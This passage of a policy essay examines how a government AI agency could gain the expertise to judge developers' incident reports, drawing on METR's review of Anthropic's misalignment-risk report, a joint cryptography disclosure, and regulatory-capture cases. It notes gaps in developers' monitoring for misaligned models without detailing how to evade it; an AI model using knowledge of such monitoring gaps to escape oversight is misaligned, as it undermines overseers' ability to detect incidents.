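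That distinction matters to an official because a model that is safe only for lack of certain abilities may become unsafe when the next version gains them. If the safeguards are what make it safe, they may also work on a more capable version. An official without expert help could easily have read "low risk" and looked no further. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk.

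Examples withheld from the public version of the review led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other experts cannot check whether METR judged those examples fairly, and other developers cannot find out whether their own monitoring has the same gaps. An agency that relied on public documents would probably have been too optimistic about Anthropic's monitoring, which has to detect an incident before Anthropic can report it.

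Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the examples private, since describing what its monitoring misses could help someone evade it. A government agency could have received the examples in confidence, but without legal powers it would have needed the company's agreement, as METR did. METR had the expertise to see how weak some of the evidence was, but it could not get the missing evidence through expertise alone.

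### The cryptography disclosure

Government experts were in a much stronger position in December 2026. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

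The government had already acted on December 2, when the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The United States also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new, that it was valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This disclosure easily passes Healey's test because it led to a decision in days or less.

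Officials could judge the discovery because their agencies have employed mathematicians for generations. James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them. GCHQ also helps fund an institute at the University of Bristol whose mathematicians spend half their time on GCHQ's problems and half on their own research. The NSA has long been one of the largest employers of mathematicians in the United States. An outside consultant could not confirm that a weakness is new, because they could not know what the agencies' experts have already found in secret.

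Intelligence agencies keep mathematicians on government salaries, so pay may matter less than CAISSI's situation suggests. They offer problems that people cannot work on anywhere else. An AI agency could do the same if its staff could study incidents and unreleased models from every developer, which nobody at a single company can do. But the intelligence agencies built their teams over decades, and far fewer companies were competing for mathematicians when they began.

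The government also benefited from being able to check the mathematics without the company that produced it. Once its experts had the argument, they could go through it line by line without knowing which model had found it or how the company had trained that model. Experts cannot check a control incident in the same way, because the explanation lies in the developer's own transcripts and test design. The companies also had less to lose in December, because they were reporting a weakness in other people's mathematics rather than a failure of their own.

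Expertise elsewhere in government can be a poor substitute for an agency's own. In 2006, NIST approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the NSA had helped to develop. Researchers at Microsoft showed the next year that its designers could have built in a secret way to predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. A committee of outside experts then advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could evaluate the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. CAISSI would need the same ability if it relied on the intelligence agencies or the developers to interpret incident reports.

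### Experts with ties to the companies

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, or may want to. An agency that borrows or hires them gets knowledge it could hardly get otherwise, but it also risks capture, in which it begins to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee.

An agency that relies on a company's employees for expertise may not learn everything they know. The FAA lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing employees acting for the agency had failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived potential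 pressure that could compromise their work for the FAA.

Shared careers are less clearly harmful. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers and found that those who later joined law firms defending companies against the SEC had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. The pattern was weaker for lawyers based in Washington. By contrast, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

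These results are compatible because a lawyer can impress future employers by winning a difficult case, while an examiner gains little from a firm by rejecting its applications. An AI official who explains an incident well might impress every developer, but deciding that a near-miss needs no follow-up would please only the developer involved, and nobody else might ever know. The danger is therefore greatest in routine confidential decisions, and a confidential reporting system would produce many of them.

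Secondments carry a larger risk for AI than for cybersecurity. A bank employee who spends a day a week at Britain's cyber agency will rarely handle a report from their own bank or a direct competitor. In AI, almost every serious report would come from a secondee's employer or one of its rivals, because there are so few frontier developers. Developers would also hesitate to send details of an unreleased model to an office where a competitor's employee worked, which would undermine reporting.

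An agency could have secondees train its staff, design drills and write forms, but not let them work on individual reports. For that work, it would do better to hire people outright, including former employees of the developers. US law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so a new hire with shares in a developer would usually have to sell them or stay out of its cases. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, which may keep out some of the people an agency most needs.

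The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors get to know a plant and its staff very well. To keep them from becoming too familiar, the commission limits them to seven years at the same plant. AI changes faster than nuclear power, so an agency might move its specialists between AI developers every year or two. They would lose some of their knowledge of each company but learn how the others handle the same problems.

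### A trial of the analysts

Before an agency has to handle thousands of reports, a fairly easy test could show how much expertise it needs. Developers could supply 100 old alerts from their tests, including ten that later turned out to be early signs of a serious incident. The alerts should come from nonpublic cases, so that nobody recognizes them, and should contain only what the company's staff knew at the time. Analysts would then choose the 20 that most deserved urgent follow-up.

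Anyone choosing at random would find two of the ten on average. If CAISI's specialists found eight, experienced cybersecurity analysts from CISA found seven, and general officials found three, the kind of expertise CISA already has would be nearly enough, and the case for a large new AI staff would be weaker. If CISA's analysts also found only three, the government would need to hire AI specialists before it passed a broad reporting law. If nobody did much better than chance, the early signs would be too faint to show in a written report, and the money would be better spent on inspectors with access to the developers' systems.

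METR or another outside group could take the same test, which would show whether paying outsiders works as well as hiring. A group of secondees could also take it, with alerts from their own employers mixed in. If they identified serious alerts from their employers' competitors more reliably than those from their employers, the agency would have direct evidence of bias.

A trial like this measures only how well people read reports. To see whether the agency can act on them, CISA could include the frontier developers in a future Cyber Storm exercise and time how long a warning takes to get from one developer to the others. Once real reports arrive, the agency could publish how many of them led it to warn someone, open an investigation or change its guidance, and how many days each step took. If almost none did, the agency would be collecting information it could not use, and Congress would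 have to decide whether to give it more experts or ask for fewer reports.
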